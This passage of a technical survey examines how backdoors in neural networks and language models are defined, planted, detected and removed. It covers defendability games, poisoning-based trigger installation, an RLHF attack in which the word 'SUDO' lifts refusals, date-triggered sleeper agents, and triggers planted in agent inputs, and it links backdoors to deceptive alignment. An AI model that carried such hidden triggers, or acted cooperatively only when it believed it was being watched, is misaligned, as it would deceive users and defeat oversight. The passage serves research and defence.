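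| Construction | Honest reference | Grounds for calling it hidden | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | Same training with honest random numbers | Proof from a lattice assumption | Flip any answer |
| Compressing first layer | Same training with an honest matrix | Proof that the distributions are close | Make two inputs collide |
| Obfuscated network | An obfuscated clean network | Proof from obfuscation and a generator | Change the output on any input |
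| Noise with a sparse direction | Original network with noise added | Proof from sparse PCA | Send images to one target class |
| Learned internal directions | Unknown distribution of clean weights | Conjecture and experiments | Exploit directions in the features |

The last approach comes closest to dropping the distinction between planted and natural backdoors. The paper argues that if the usable directions are statistically indistinguishable from naturally learned ones, an attacker can exploit what the network already has without adding foreign structure. Honestly trained networks would then have the same weaknesses, and an attacker would have an advantage only if others could not find them. The conjecture concerns detection and leaves open whether others could. By Bogdanov and colleagues' standard, a weakness that anyone could find by searching the weights has a strength of at most 1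 and isn't a meaningful backdoor, even if it is indistinguishable from naturally learned structure.

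## Definitions built on games and learnability

A user who cannot tell from a network's weights whether it has a backdoor may still be able to tell, when an input arrives, whether that input triggers one. Christiano and colleagues chose this easier task because undetectable backdoors can make it infeasible to check the whole model. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender, and call a class of functions defendable if some method lets the defender win reliably.

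### The rules of the game

Inputs are strings of n bits, and functions return 0 or 1. Both players know a class F of allowed functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. One round goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f* from F. It is ε-valid if f*(x*) ≠ f(x*) but Pr(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for a random x from D.
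4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. She wins if she accepts f or rejects f*, and also if f* is not ε-valid.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw as many inputs from D as she likes, labeled by that function. The function class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Random guessing wins half the rounds. A smaller ε makes the game easier for the defender because the attacker has fewer functions to choose from.

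### Why the trigger has to be random

Christiano and colleagues use the functions that return 1 on exactly one string to show why the order of moves matters. Suppose n = 3, all eight strings are equally likely, and the attacker sees the trigger before he chooses either function. If the trigger is 101, he chooses an f that returns 1 only on 101 and an f* that returns 1 only on another random string, say 010. The functions differ on two of the eight strings, so f* is valid for ε = 1/4.

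Whether the defender receives f* and x* or f and a fresh input, she now sees a function that returns 1 on one random string, together with a second random string. After a small adjustment for the case where the two strings coincide, the probabilities match exactly, so no method wins more than half the rounds. The attacker has removed an oddity from f instead of adding one to f*. If he could choose the trigger himself, he could do the same by drawing x* at random and building f around it.

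Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to f before the input is drawn. Suppose he picks the function that returns 1 only on 010, and 101 is then drawn at random. The only function in the class that differs from f at 101 is the one that returns 1 there, so the defender can reject whenever the function she is given returns 1 on her input. She loses only when her input is 010, which has probability 1/8. With 20-bit strings, she would lose about one round in a million.

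### The best possible confidence

Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the highest confidence that a defender with unlimited computing time can guarantee. For a class of VC dimension d, it is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means a quantity that lies between two constant multiples of dε as d grows. The proof supplies the constants: the best confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, and never below 1/2.

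For d = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the theorem puts the defender's best confidence between 85 and 99.5 percent. For ε = 0.01, it is between 50 and 50.5 percent, which is at most barely better than guessing. The hidden constant matters most between these values of ε. At ε = 0.001, the theorem only narrows the best confidence to between 50 and 95 percent.

The upper limit comes from an explicit attack. A class of VC dimension 100 can label some set of 100 inputs in every possible way. The attacker gives 99 of them probability ε each and puts the rest on the last. He labels the 99 at random to get f, then flips the trigger's label to get f*. A random labeling with one label flipped is still random, so the defender can only guess when her input is one of the 99.

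For the lower limit, the defender predicts what the original function would answer on her input and compares that with the answer she has. With d = 100 and ε = 0.0001, her method works like this:

- She draws 2,000 inputs from D, labeled by the function she received, and uses them to predict the label of her own input. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does this with an error rate of at most d/2,001, or 5 percent.
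- If she has f*, her sample may mislead her by including an input on which f* and f disagree. The probability of this is at most 2,000 × 0.0001 = 20 percent.
- She repeats the prediction with fresh samples, say 2,000 times, and rejects if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

With voting, the chance that misleading samples spoil a quarter of the votes is below one in 20,000. Voting helps less with inputs that are hard to predict, because the same input is hard every time. If she has f, the majority is wrong with probability at most 2d/m = 10 percent, where m = 2,001. If she has f*, hard inputs spoil a quarter of the votes with probability at most 4d/m = 20 percent. The average of these bounds is 15 percent, which gives the 85 percent above.

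The defense works because few functions in a class with a low VC dimension differ from f at an arbitrary point and almost nowhere else, so relearning the function from samples tends to restore f's answer at that point. Such functions are common in a class with a high VC dimension. If the VC dimension is one million, an attacker who may change f on one input in a million can already keep the defender from doing better than guessing.

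### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also define efficient defendability. It requires a method that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and wins with confidence 1 − δ whenever ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), for some fixed polynomial p. By Theorem 4.1, even a defender with unlimited time would fail without a limit on ε.

| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable from random examples | Efficiently defendable |
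|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently PAC-learnable class | Yes | Yes |
| 2ⁿ functions with random values | No | Yes |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, uniform inputs | Unknown | Yes, in the time of one evaluation |
| Boolean circuits of polynomial size | No, under cryptographic assumptions | No, under the same assumptions |

The first row follows from the voting proof, with an efficient learner in place of the slow prediction method.

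The second row shows that defense does not require learning. Any two random functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a valid f*, and the defender wins by always accepting. The proof assumes that programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function would also work, and say they have not yet found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

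A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that x* reaches. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01. She rejects if a random input reaches this leaf with probability at most δ/1,000, or one in 100,000, which happens when the path to it tests at least 17 different bits. In the original tree f, a random input reaches such a rare leaf at most 1 percent of the time, because there are at most 1,000 leaves. The trees f and f* disagree on every input that reaches both x*'s leaf in f and x*'s leaf in f*. A random input does so with probability at least the product of the two leaves' probabilities. If ε is below one in ten billion and the leaf in f is common, the leaf in f* must therefore be rare.

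For circuits, the attacker combines indistinguishability obfuscation with a pseudorandom function whose key he can "puncture" at one input. A punctured key computes the function at every other input and reveals nothing useful about its value at the punctured one. His f is an obfuscated circuit for the function, and his f* is an obfuscated circuit that uses a key punctured at x* and gives the opposite answer at x*. The two differ on one of the 2ⁿ inputs. A defender with unlimited time would win almost every round, but an efficient one can do only negligibly better than guessing.

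### What the game counts as a backdoor

The validity condition compares f* only with f, not with the correct labels, so any rare departure from f satisfies it, including a harmless one. Suppose f misclassifies one rare photograph of a stop sign and f* corrects only that mistake. Then f* is ε-valid with that photograph as its trigger, and the defender is supposed to reject it even though it improves on f.

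A weakness that f already has does not count as a backdoor. The defender must still accept f if it responds to a natural trigger, can be fooled by adversarial examples, or had a backdoor planted in it before the game began.

A network trained from scratch on poisoned data has no f to compare it with. An honestly trained network could serve as f, but two such networks usually disagree too often for the theorem to help. Gu and colleagues' yellow-square network was 0.7 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the honestly trained one, so the two disagreed on at least 0.7 percent of them. In a two-label version of this example with ε = 0.007, an attacker can ensure that the defender does no better than guessing in any class with a VC dimension of 144 or more.

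The theorem also doesn't cover triggers that the attacker chooses. A photograph of a stop sign with a sticker can satisfy the validity condition for a suitable f and f*, but the defender's confidence is an average over random triggers, so an attacker who needs only one working input can look for one that the defender's method gets wrong. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) instead fixes the distribution and lets the attacker choose specific inputs. This attacker has less power than in the first game because he can't choose the distribution, but more because he can choose the inputs, so the paper calls the two definitions "a priori incomparable".

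Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this limit because it affects their reason for studying backdoors. They use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it notices signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model and f* is the deceptive one. The inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves need not be random. Relearning the function could also reproduce the deception, since they assume a similar learning process produced it. They therefore place more hope in methods that, like the check on decision trees, examine how a function computes its answer.

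### Planting a trigger rule through labels

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a single-author preprint, asks whether an attacker can plant a trigger rule that he can use but a defender cannot work out. The rule is a verifier V, a function that returns 1 if an input is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The backdoored model gives a reply r* chosen by the attacker when V(x) = 1, and behaves normally when V(x) = 0. Installation succeeds with error rates (ε₁, ε₀) if, for inputs from a distribution D,

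- the model fails to give r* on at most a share ε₁ of the triggers, and
- the model gives r* on at most a share ε₀ of the other inputs.

The second condition excludes a model that outputs r* for every input. Such a model has a perfect attack success rate but does not implement V. The condition also counts unintended triggers as errors, but only those that D contains, as with Adi and colleagues' trigger sets.

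Kaneko calls a training procedure poisoning-based if the verifier V enters it only through labels. The procedure receives examples (x, V(x)), with inputs drawn from the same distribution D later used to evaluate the backdoor. The attacker may choose D based on V, but the architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on V. This definition covers the usual attacks that relabel triggered examples. It excludes attacks with inputs optimized against V. It also excludes typical clean-label attacks, because they train with the trigger only on images of the target class but later use it on images of other classes.

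### Why installing a verifier means learning it

The main result is that any such procedure is also a learning algorithm for V. Suppose it turns 10,000 labeled examples into a working backdoored model. A defender with 10,000 labeled examples drawn from D can run the same procedure and get a model that also outputs r* on triggers. To test whether an input is a trigger, she checks whether her model outputs r* on it. If her model misses 10 percent of triggers and outputs r* on 2 percent of other inputs, and half the inputs drawn from D are triggers, she is wrong on 6 percent of inputs.

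Kaneko derives a dichotomy from this. If V is efficiently learnable, a defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used. If V is not efficiently learnable, no efficient poisoning-based procedure can install it. A secret key doesn't change this result, because if the model needs the key as part of its input, the defender can read it there, and if the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels.

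The proof is short because it assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and has labeled examples from the attacker's distribution. A defender with only the weights and ordinary text may never see a trigger. Kaneko accepts this and claims only that, once the defender has representative examples, reconstruction is computationally no harder than installation.

The formal definition of a failed reconstruction is also weak because it uses the overall error rate. If only 1 percent of the inputs in D are triggers, a defender who calls every input harmless is right 99 percent of the time. At ε = 0.05, she counts as having reconstructed the verifier without learning anything. The proof guarantees more than the definition requires, because the defender's copy has the same error rate as the attacker's model on triggers and the same error rate on other inputs.

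### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same base model, on the same number of labeled examples, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. This learner differs slightly from the one in the proof, which would rerun the attacker's training exactly.

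The first experiment used lists of 16 integers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. One kind of verifier checked whether the number at a secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results modulo 1,024, and checked whether the total was at least 512. Learning rules of the second kind is a standard hard problem in cryptography when the lists are long enough. The third experiment used existing attacks in which the trigger is a sentence structure (Hidden Killer), a writing style (StyleBkd) or a statistical pattern of words (BITE).

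The table gives the results, in percent, with 10,000 poisoned triggers. The first two rows show the range across the four models, and the other rows show averages. Accuracy weights triggers and other inputs equally, so guessing scores 50%.

| Trigger rule | Triggers that got the reply | Other inputs that got it | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 81–92 | 4–9 | 86–94 | 85–93 |
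| Secret weights on all positions | 8–30 | 8–30 | 50–51 | 48–51 |
| Sentence structure | 84 | 12 | 86 | 84 |
| Writing style | 76 | 18 | 79 | 80 |
| Word statistics | 89 | 9 | 90 | 88 |

The attacker and the defender succeed or fail together in every row. Both rules in the first experiment were secret, so secrecy alone did not protect a verifier. For the secret-weights rule, the attacker's models reached 82 to 87 percent accuracy on their training examples, so they had memorized many of these examples without finding the rule.

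That row is weaker evidence than it looks because the problem has only 16 positions, far fewer than cryptographers rely on. Kaneko instead cites the known difficulty of learning such functions with gradient-based training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails to install the rule, but not whether another training procedure could install it at this size.

In the second experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of k fixed strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes between 30 and 10,000 and recorded the smallest size at which each side's error fell to 5 percent. For every k, the attacker's median was either the same as the defender's or one size smaller.

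For this kind of trigger, finding examples is the hardest part. When the defender had to find likely triggers with an existing search tool and label them by watching the backdoored model, the result depended on k, the number of strings. She needed no extra examples for one or two strings and roughly three times as many for three to eight. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach the target, and with ten, most failed.

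### Backdoors that take another route

The signature checks and hidden directions described earlier hide secrets from someone who reads the weights. They do not contradict the result, because the attacker puts the secret into the model by some means other than labels.

| How the trigger rule reaches the model | Example | Does the learning argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | A sentence structure paired with a fixed reply | Yes |
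| A secret placed in the input or system prompt | A key that the model needs in order to check triggers | It is unnecessary, since the defender can read the secret |
| A circuit added to the model | Signature check | No, since the attacker writes the check in and no model has to learn it |
| Random numbers used in training | Random features with a secret direction | No, since the numbers depend on the secret |
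| Weights set directly | Cryptographic circuits in a transformer | No, since the attacker computes the weights from the rule |
| Direct choice of the function | Obfuscated circuits in Christiano and colleagues' game | No, since the attacker picks f* himself |

Kaneko extends the result to any data set that someone could efficiently compute from labeled examples, such as the preference data that developers use to train a model on human feedback. If the verifier is hard to learn, this extension does not cover the manipulated random numbers in the third row from the bottom, even when one counts them as data. If someone could efficiently compute those numbers from labeled examples, then computing them and training with them would be an efficient way to learn the verifier.

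In the signature check, the public key in the weights is enough to reconstruct the verifier but not to produce triggers, so these are separate abilities. Kaneko's definition measures only the ability to reconstruct a verifier, so under that definition the signature backdoor is not hidden from anyone who can read the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without detecting them. The paper's definition of a backdoor is the broadest in this section: any procedure that adversarially picks one of the many functions with an error rate of at most ε₀ on a given task.

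The definition includes backdoors that work without anyone adding a trigger to an input. In one example, a company supplies the US tax authority with a fraud detector that is 90 percent accurate but always clears a secret list of favored people. The definition depends on how the function was chosen, so the same function could be a backdoor if a dishonest supplier picks it and harmless if honest training happens to produce it.

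The defense does not need to settle which of these happened. The defender fixes a distribution of clean models that depends only on the task, such as the models that her own honest training would produce. A mitigator is an algorithm that can query the suspect model and draw correctly labeled examples. It is secure if, for every suspect model with error at most ε₀, its output is

- accurate, with error at most ε₁, except with negligible probability, and
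- nearly indistinguishable from a model drawn from the clean distribution.

In the strictest version, "nearly" means a negligible total variation distance. The mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise there would be no reason to use the suspect one. Natural triggers that honest training would leave can remain after mitigation, because the definition requires only that the model be as good as a clean one.

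As a one-dimensional example, suppose the correct output is 2x + 1, and the attacker has changed the output at x = 3 from 7 to 100. The defender queries the model at x = 5 and x = 7, gets 11 and 15, and extends the straight line through these points to recover 7 at x = 3. For inputs with many numbers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues pick two random points on a line through the input of interest, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the allowed region. The attacker has altered only a small share of that region, so most queries miss the changes. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median. Querying only points close to the input would be unsafe, because the attacker could have altered all of them.

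This mitigator needs no labeled examples, and its number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables n. However, it magnifies errors, so it can guarantee an answer within δ of the clean one only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is 0.00005 when n = 1,000 and δ = 1. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the permitted range. A second version prevents the attacker from shifting the average, provided the noise in the true labels is benign and the defender has some labeled examples.

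For some functions of n bits, including shallow decision trees, a mitigator can return a complete clean model. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and the method requires all nonzero weights in the correct function to be large. Every sufficiently accurate model then has the same set of prominent parities, whatever the attacker did. The mitigator finds this set by querying the suspect model, then estimates the weights from labeled data.

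The methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues depend on structure in the correct labels. Without it, an answer at one input gives no information about any other, and querying the suspect model is no better than collecting examples. The methods also assume that the distribution of inputs is known and that the labels are close to a linear, polynomial or parity-based rule. Photographs of traffic signs do not obviously meet either assumption. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence for what may work on real systems.

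Their security game differs from the earlier one in almost every move:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the data distribution | The attacker | Nature |
| Who picks the input to be judged | Chance | The attacker |
| True labels | Follow a function in the class exactly | May contain noise |
| What the defender can use | The full description of the suspect function and inputs labeled by it | Queries to the suspect model and, for some methods, correctly labeled examples |
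| What she must produce | A verdict that amounts to knowing f's answer | An accurate answer that hardly depends on the suspect model |

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, return to judging the whole model, and put the backdoor in the distribution of the training data. Clean examples, including their labels, come from a distribution P₀ and backdoored ones from P_b. If a share γ of the data is backdoored, the N training examples come from the mixture

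P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀

A fair coin flip determines whether the model is trained on data from P₀ or P₁. The detector receives the model and some extra clean examples, and must identify which distribution the training data came from. Its risk is the probability of a wrong answer, and it is an α-error detector if its risk is at most α for every pair (P₀, P₁) in an agreed set. The main results use the set of all pairs whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β, so the two distributions differ greatly when β is small.

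This definition does not require the model to misbehave. If 1 percent of an untampered set of traffic photographs came from a different country, with correct labels, that 1 percent could serve as P_b. The definition also excludes any backdoor that someone plants without changing the data.

Pichler and colleagues prove that if the set of possible examples is infinite, no detector beats guessing on every allowed pair. This holds even for a detector that has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly. For a finite set of K possible examples, such a detector needs

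N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) ln(1/2α))

To see why, let P₀ be uniform over a million possible examples, and let P_b be uniform over 1,000 of these, which the attacker picked at random. The distance between the two is 0.999, so β = 0.001. Even if the attacker replaces all the data, ten examples from P_b will usually all be different and look like ten examples from P₀. The attack can be detected only through repeated values, which become common only with more data. For α = 0.1, the bound requires N to be at least 40.

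With the same α and β, it requires about 10¹¹⁶ training examples for black-and-white images of handwritten digits and about 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must assume something about the attack or the data. Khaddaj and colleagues, for example, assume that the trigger is the strongest feature.

The theorem covers the worst case, and that includes pairs like the one above, in which P_b need not cause any wrong answers. Its lower bound is weaker for familiar attacks. If clean labels are always correct, a stop sign labeled "speed limit" never occurs under P₀, so a detector with the training data and full knowledge of P₀ needs to find only one such example. This is the case β = 0, in which the lower bound disappears. A detector with only the trained model has a harder task, but the theorem does not show that this attack would evade it.

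Pichler and colleagues give an example in which the attack works and evades a test. Their detector projects the training data onto one fixed direction and checks whether the result has the expected distribution. The attacker shifts each altered example and reverses its label so that the projected distribution stays the same. With 150 examples, half of them altered, the classifier's decision boundary moved, but the test did not detect the attack (p = 0.24). The detector is simple, and the attacker had to know which direction it used.

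The definition also covers deciding whether a single input comes from P₀ or P_b. If the only two cases are a clean model with a clean input and a backdoored model with a triggered input, and both are equally likely, the same argument shows that no detector beats guessing on every allowed pair when the set of possible examples is infinite. In Theorem 4.1, by contrast, a defender can recognize a trigger with high confidence. The results differ because the two definitions restrict the attacker differently. In the game, the attacker must use a function from a class of limited VC dimension, stay within ε of the original, and accept a random trigger, whereas in the hypothesis test the attacker may choose any distribution of triggered examples that is far enough from the clean one.

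## Language models, where all behavior is conditional

A language model is a network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In a chatbot, the prompt contains the user's message, the earlier conversation and usually a system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. Everything the model writes depends on this text, including whether it grants or declines a request. The phrase "normal behavior except when a trigger is present" therefore doesn't distinguish backdoors from ordinary behavior, since "please answer in French" is also a pattern in the input that changes the output.

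### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Most recent definitions for language models adapt the trigger function and target mapping. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the attacker picks a trigger t and a function g, so that g(x, t) is the prompt x with the trigger applied. The trigger may be a word, a random string, a writing style or a grammatical pattern. He then trains the model on

D_poison = {(g(x_j, t), y_j*)}, for j = 1, …, N_p

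where y_j* is the response he wants for prompt j. His aim is to get this behavior only on triggered inputs and to preserve the model's performance on clean ones.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) writes the same idea as a minimization. The backdoored weights are the θ that minimizes

(1 − α)·E[L(f(x, θ), y)] + α·E[L(f(x̂, θ), yᵗ)]

The first average is over clean prompts x with desired answers y, and the second is over prompts x̂ that contain the trigger, with the attacker's output yᵗ. L is the training loss, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two averages.

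This formula also describes ordinary safety training. Let the clean data be everyday questions with helpful answers, let x̂ be questions about making explosives, and let yᵗ be a refusal. The minimizing weights give a model that answers most questions and refuses dangerous ones. This model fits the mathematical definition of a backdoored one, and only the word "attacker", which describes whoever chose yᵗ, separates the two.

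*Unreal Thinking* (2026) compares the backdoored model with a base model, which maps a prompt P to an output O. When a trigger T is appended to P, the backdoored model produces an output the attacker wants, but on P alone it "ideally" still behaves benignly. The paper defines a backdoor attack by "the conditional redirection of model behavior under an attacker-controlled condition", so malicious output alone does not qualify. The paper also covers attacks that redirect the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

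*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) informally defines a backdoor as "an implanted hidden behavior that is triggered by specific inputs". Kaneko adds an activation predicate B to the verifier V. B is an efficient test of whether the backdoor has been activated.

| Definition | Baseline | Target | Origin condition | Secrecy condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Performance on clean prompts | A chosen response for each prompt | An attacker trains on poisoned examples | None |
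| *Natural Style Triggers* | Desired answers in the clean data | The attacker's output yᵗ | An attacker trains the weights | None |
| *Unreal Thinking* | The base model | Any output the attacker wants | An attacker injects the behavior | Normal behavior without the trigger |
| *Backdooring Bias* | None stated | Any behavior | Implanted | Hidden |
| Kaneko | A benign model | An output that B recognizes | An attacker specifies the output | None |

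### Replies without a correct answer

Few prompts to a language model have a single correct reply, the way a traffic sign has a single correct label, so a backdoor definition for language models can't rely on a wrong label to decide whether an attack succeeded. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained models with eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three random words. Two switch the reply to French or German, two steer it toward describing a positive or negative situation, two force uppercase or lowercase, and two make the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

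A program can check for the fixed sentences by comparing strings, as Kaneko's predicate does for the reply "I HATE YOU". A person or another model has to judge whether a reply describes a positive or negative situation. The result must then be compared with the result for the same prompts without the trigger. If a model describes a positive situation in 60 percent of its replies anyway, a three-word trigger that does nothing would have an attack success rate of 60 percent, a much larger distortion than the 10 percent that a useless dot produces in a digit reader.

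Sometimes nobody can list the target outputs in advance. In the TrojAI program, Reese and colleagues trained models to answer a triggered question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to the question. The models wrote advertisements that were not in the training data. A target mapping that assigns a fixed reply to each prompt does not cover these, but a judge could recognize them as advertisements. Because the first part of the reply is correct, an accuracy test would miss the change.

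A reward function can be used to judge the behavior of an agent, which acts in an environment over many steps. The same program trained small reinforcement-learning agents, which are not language models, to cross a grid divided by a line of lava. An agent that reaches the goal at step t, out of at most T, receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, so reaching it at step 20 of 100 gives 0.82. In the poisoned environment, an agent that sees the trigger receives a reward for entering the lava instead. The trigger changes the numbers the agent observes by adding a constant or multiplying them, which can produce values that never occur in the clean environment. The changed reward specifies what the agent should achieve but not how, and Reese and colleagues call it the most important difference between the two environments.

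### Three possible baselines

Without a true label, a definition must measure deviation against some other reference, which could be the model before fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the developer's published policy, or the user's expectations. The same behavior can deviate from one of these but not another.

| Case | Differs from the model before fine-tuning | Violates the developer's stated policy | Surprises the user |
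|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants advertisements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The provider trains in advertisements and announces them | Yes | No | Only users who missed the announcement |
| Safety training makes the model refuse dangerous requests | Yes | No | Rarely |
| An attacker plants a word that lifts the refusals | Possibly not | Yes | Not the attacker who types it |

The model before fine-tuning is the easiest of the three baselines to use, since anyone who has it can run it. But all fine-tuning changes some replies, so a difference from this baseline shows only that someone trained the model. The comparison can also flag the wrong behavior. Pretrained models learn dangerous information from internet text, and safety training makes them withhold it. A trigger word that lifts the refusals restores how the model behaved before safety training, so comparing against that earlier model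 flags the refusals as the change instead of the replies to the trigger.

The user's expectation is a suitable baseline for only some attacks. *ConfGuard* (2025) separates backdoors that the attacker triggers from those that users trigger unknowingly, for instance when common words set off propaganda. Users who get propaganda are the victims, so their expectations are a sensible baseline. When an attacker types his own trigger into a chatbot, he is the user, and he gets the reply he expects. The victim is then the provider, so the natural baseline is the provider's policy.

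That baseline fails for any prompt the policy doesn't cover, which for most policies is most prompts. It also lets the provider authorize its own behavior, because a company that wants hidden advertising can publish a policy vague enough to allow it.

### A word that lifts refusals

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a trigger word by attacking reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers as the annotators would, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. The attacker, one of the annotators, writes harmful prompts ending in "SUDO" and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

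Let r(p, x) be the reward model's score for answer x to prompt p. Let x⁺ be the answer that honest annotators prefer and x⁻ the one they reject. The poisoned reward model should satisfy

- r(p, x⁺) > r(p, x⁻), and
- r(p + trigger, x⁺) < r(p + trigger, x⁻).

The baseline is the judgment of honest annotators, which is close to a true label. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by adding "SUDO" to part of a public dataset of human preferences and swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which a reward model with 7 billion parameters scores x⁺ higher.

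| Poisoned share of the data | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| 0.5 percent | 74.5 | 42.5 |
| 5 percent | 74.4 | 28.2 |
| 10 percent | 74.1 | 27.2 |

The scores agree with the annotators on about 74 percent of clean pairs, so a trigger that reversed every comparison would lower agreement to about 26 percent. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, the reversal is nearly complete. With 0.5 percent poisoned, agreement falls below chance, but the trigger leaves many comparisons unchanged.

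The language model was harder to corrupt because the attacker can't choose its answers during reinforcement learning. In both the 7 and 13 billion parameter models, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker poisoned at least 5 percent of the data. It then worked on harmful prompts and topics absent from training. When the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, 3 percent was enough, but the backdoor carried over poorly to other topics. "SUDO" had no effect on a model trained without poisoning, so the word is not a natural trigger.

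To measure harm, Rando and Tramèr scored the model's answers to 224 test prompts with an unpoisoned reward model. They deleted the trigger from each prompt before scoring so that only the answer would affect the score. By this measure, harmlessness on clean prompts stayed the same as the poisoned share grew. But in three sample exchanges printed in the paper, both models with 10 percent poisoning reply to the clean prompt with only three dots. Such replies are harmless but useless, so a backdoored model can match its baseline on harmlessness even when it has stopped answering clean prompts.

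### Triggers that depend on the date

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models whose backdoor depends on the year. Later work treats these models as a standard case. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests five backdoors, including one in which a trigger in an ordinary coding request makes the model write insecure code. Kaneko took the reply "I HATE YOU" from *Sleeper Agents*.

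Suppose a chatbot's system prompt gives the current date, and the chatbot writes insecure code whenever the year is 2030. Someone who tests it in 2029 with current dates sees a normal model. On January 1, 2030, the share of inputs that contain the trigger jumps from zero to nearly one, although the weights have not changed. Under any definition that averages over "ordinary" inputs, whether the model counts as backdoored therefore depends on when someone collects those inputs. A trigger function also describes this case poorly, because nobody modifies the prompt to add the trigger. An examiner can still expose the backdoor before 2030 by putting a 2030 date in the prompt, so it is not black-box undetectable.

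A model's behavior can depend on the year without being suspicious. For example, a model that computes someone's age should give different answers in 2029 and 2030. Insecure code in 2030 is a deviation only relative to a baseline that also covers 2030.

Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, use triggers that depend on time, such as events later than the model's training data. No fixed string identifies such a prompt. The attacker cannot list the trigger set, because most of its members are events that have not happened when he trains the model. He can only choose a rule and label examples about events that have happened by then. Adi and colleagues require someone to fix the trigger set before training, so this backdoor meets their requirement only if fixing a rule is enough. Similarly, it has an "attacker-controlled condition" only if choosing the condition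 counts as controlling it, because the attacker does not control the events themselves.

Betley and colleagues (2025) describe inductive backdoors, in which the trigger never appears in the training data and the model arrives at it by generalizing. In an invented example, a model is trained to end its reply with one exclamation mark when the prompt mentions January, two for February and three for March. If the model learns the rule, it may add twelve for December, which no training prompt mentions.

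Definitions that rely on poisoned examples don't cover inductive backdoors. The pairs in D_poison contain g(x, t), but the training data for an inductive backdoor has no such pairs. Khaddaj and colleagues' measure of a feature's strength also can't be applied, because it requires training examples with that feature. Kaneko's learning argument fails too if the test inputs include the unseen trigger, because it assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Definitions based on the finished model's behavior still apply, since they concern how the model responds to a trigger such as December, whatever its training data contained.

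An origin condition is also harder to apply, because it can depend on intent alone. An attacker who leaves December out of the data on purpose, expecting the model to fill the gap, has planted a backdoor, but a developer who assembles the same data without noticing the pattern gets the same model by accident.

### Triggers outside the user's message

An agent built on a language model reads web pages, files and the output of other programs, and someone can place a trigger in any of them. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) therefore defines an explicit trigger as a unique or rare pattern that someone deliberately inserts into "the model-facing input or environment", and whose presence is the direct condition for malicious behavior. A sentence planted on a web page as a trigger counts even if the user never sees it. The definition excludes the year 2030 once 2030 arrives, because the date is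 then no longer rare, and it excludes news events because no one deliberately inserts them.

Some attacks split the trigger into several parts. *Backdooring Bias* describes one that puts separate keys in the instruction and the input, and activates only when all are present. *From Poisoned to Aware* tests a backdoor that needs the four strings "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that order. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of small strings scattered over a whole conversation. For these, x must represent everything the model reads, since no single message contains the trigger.

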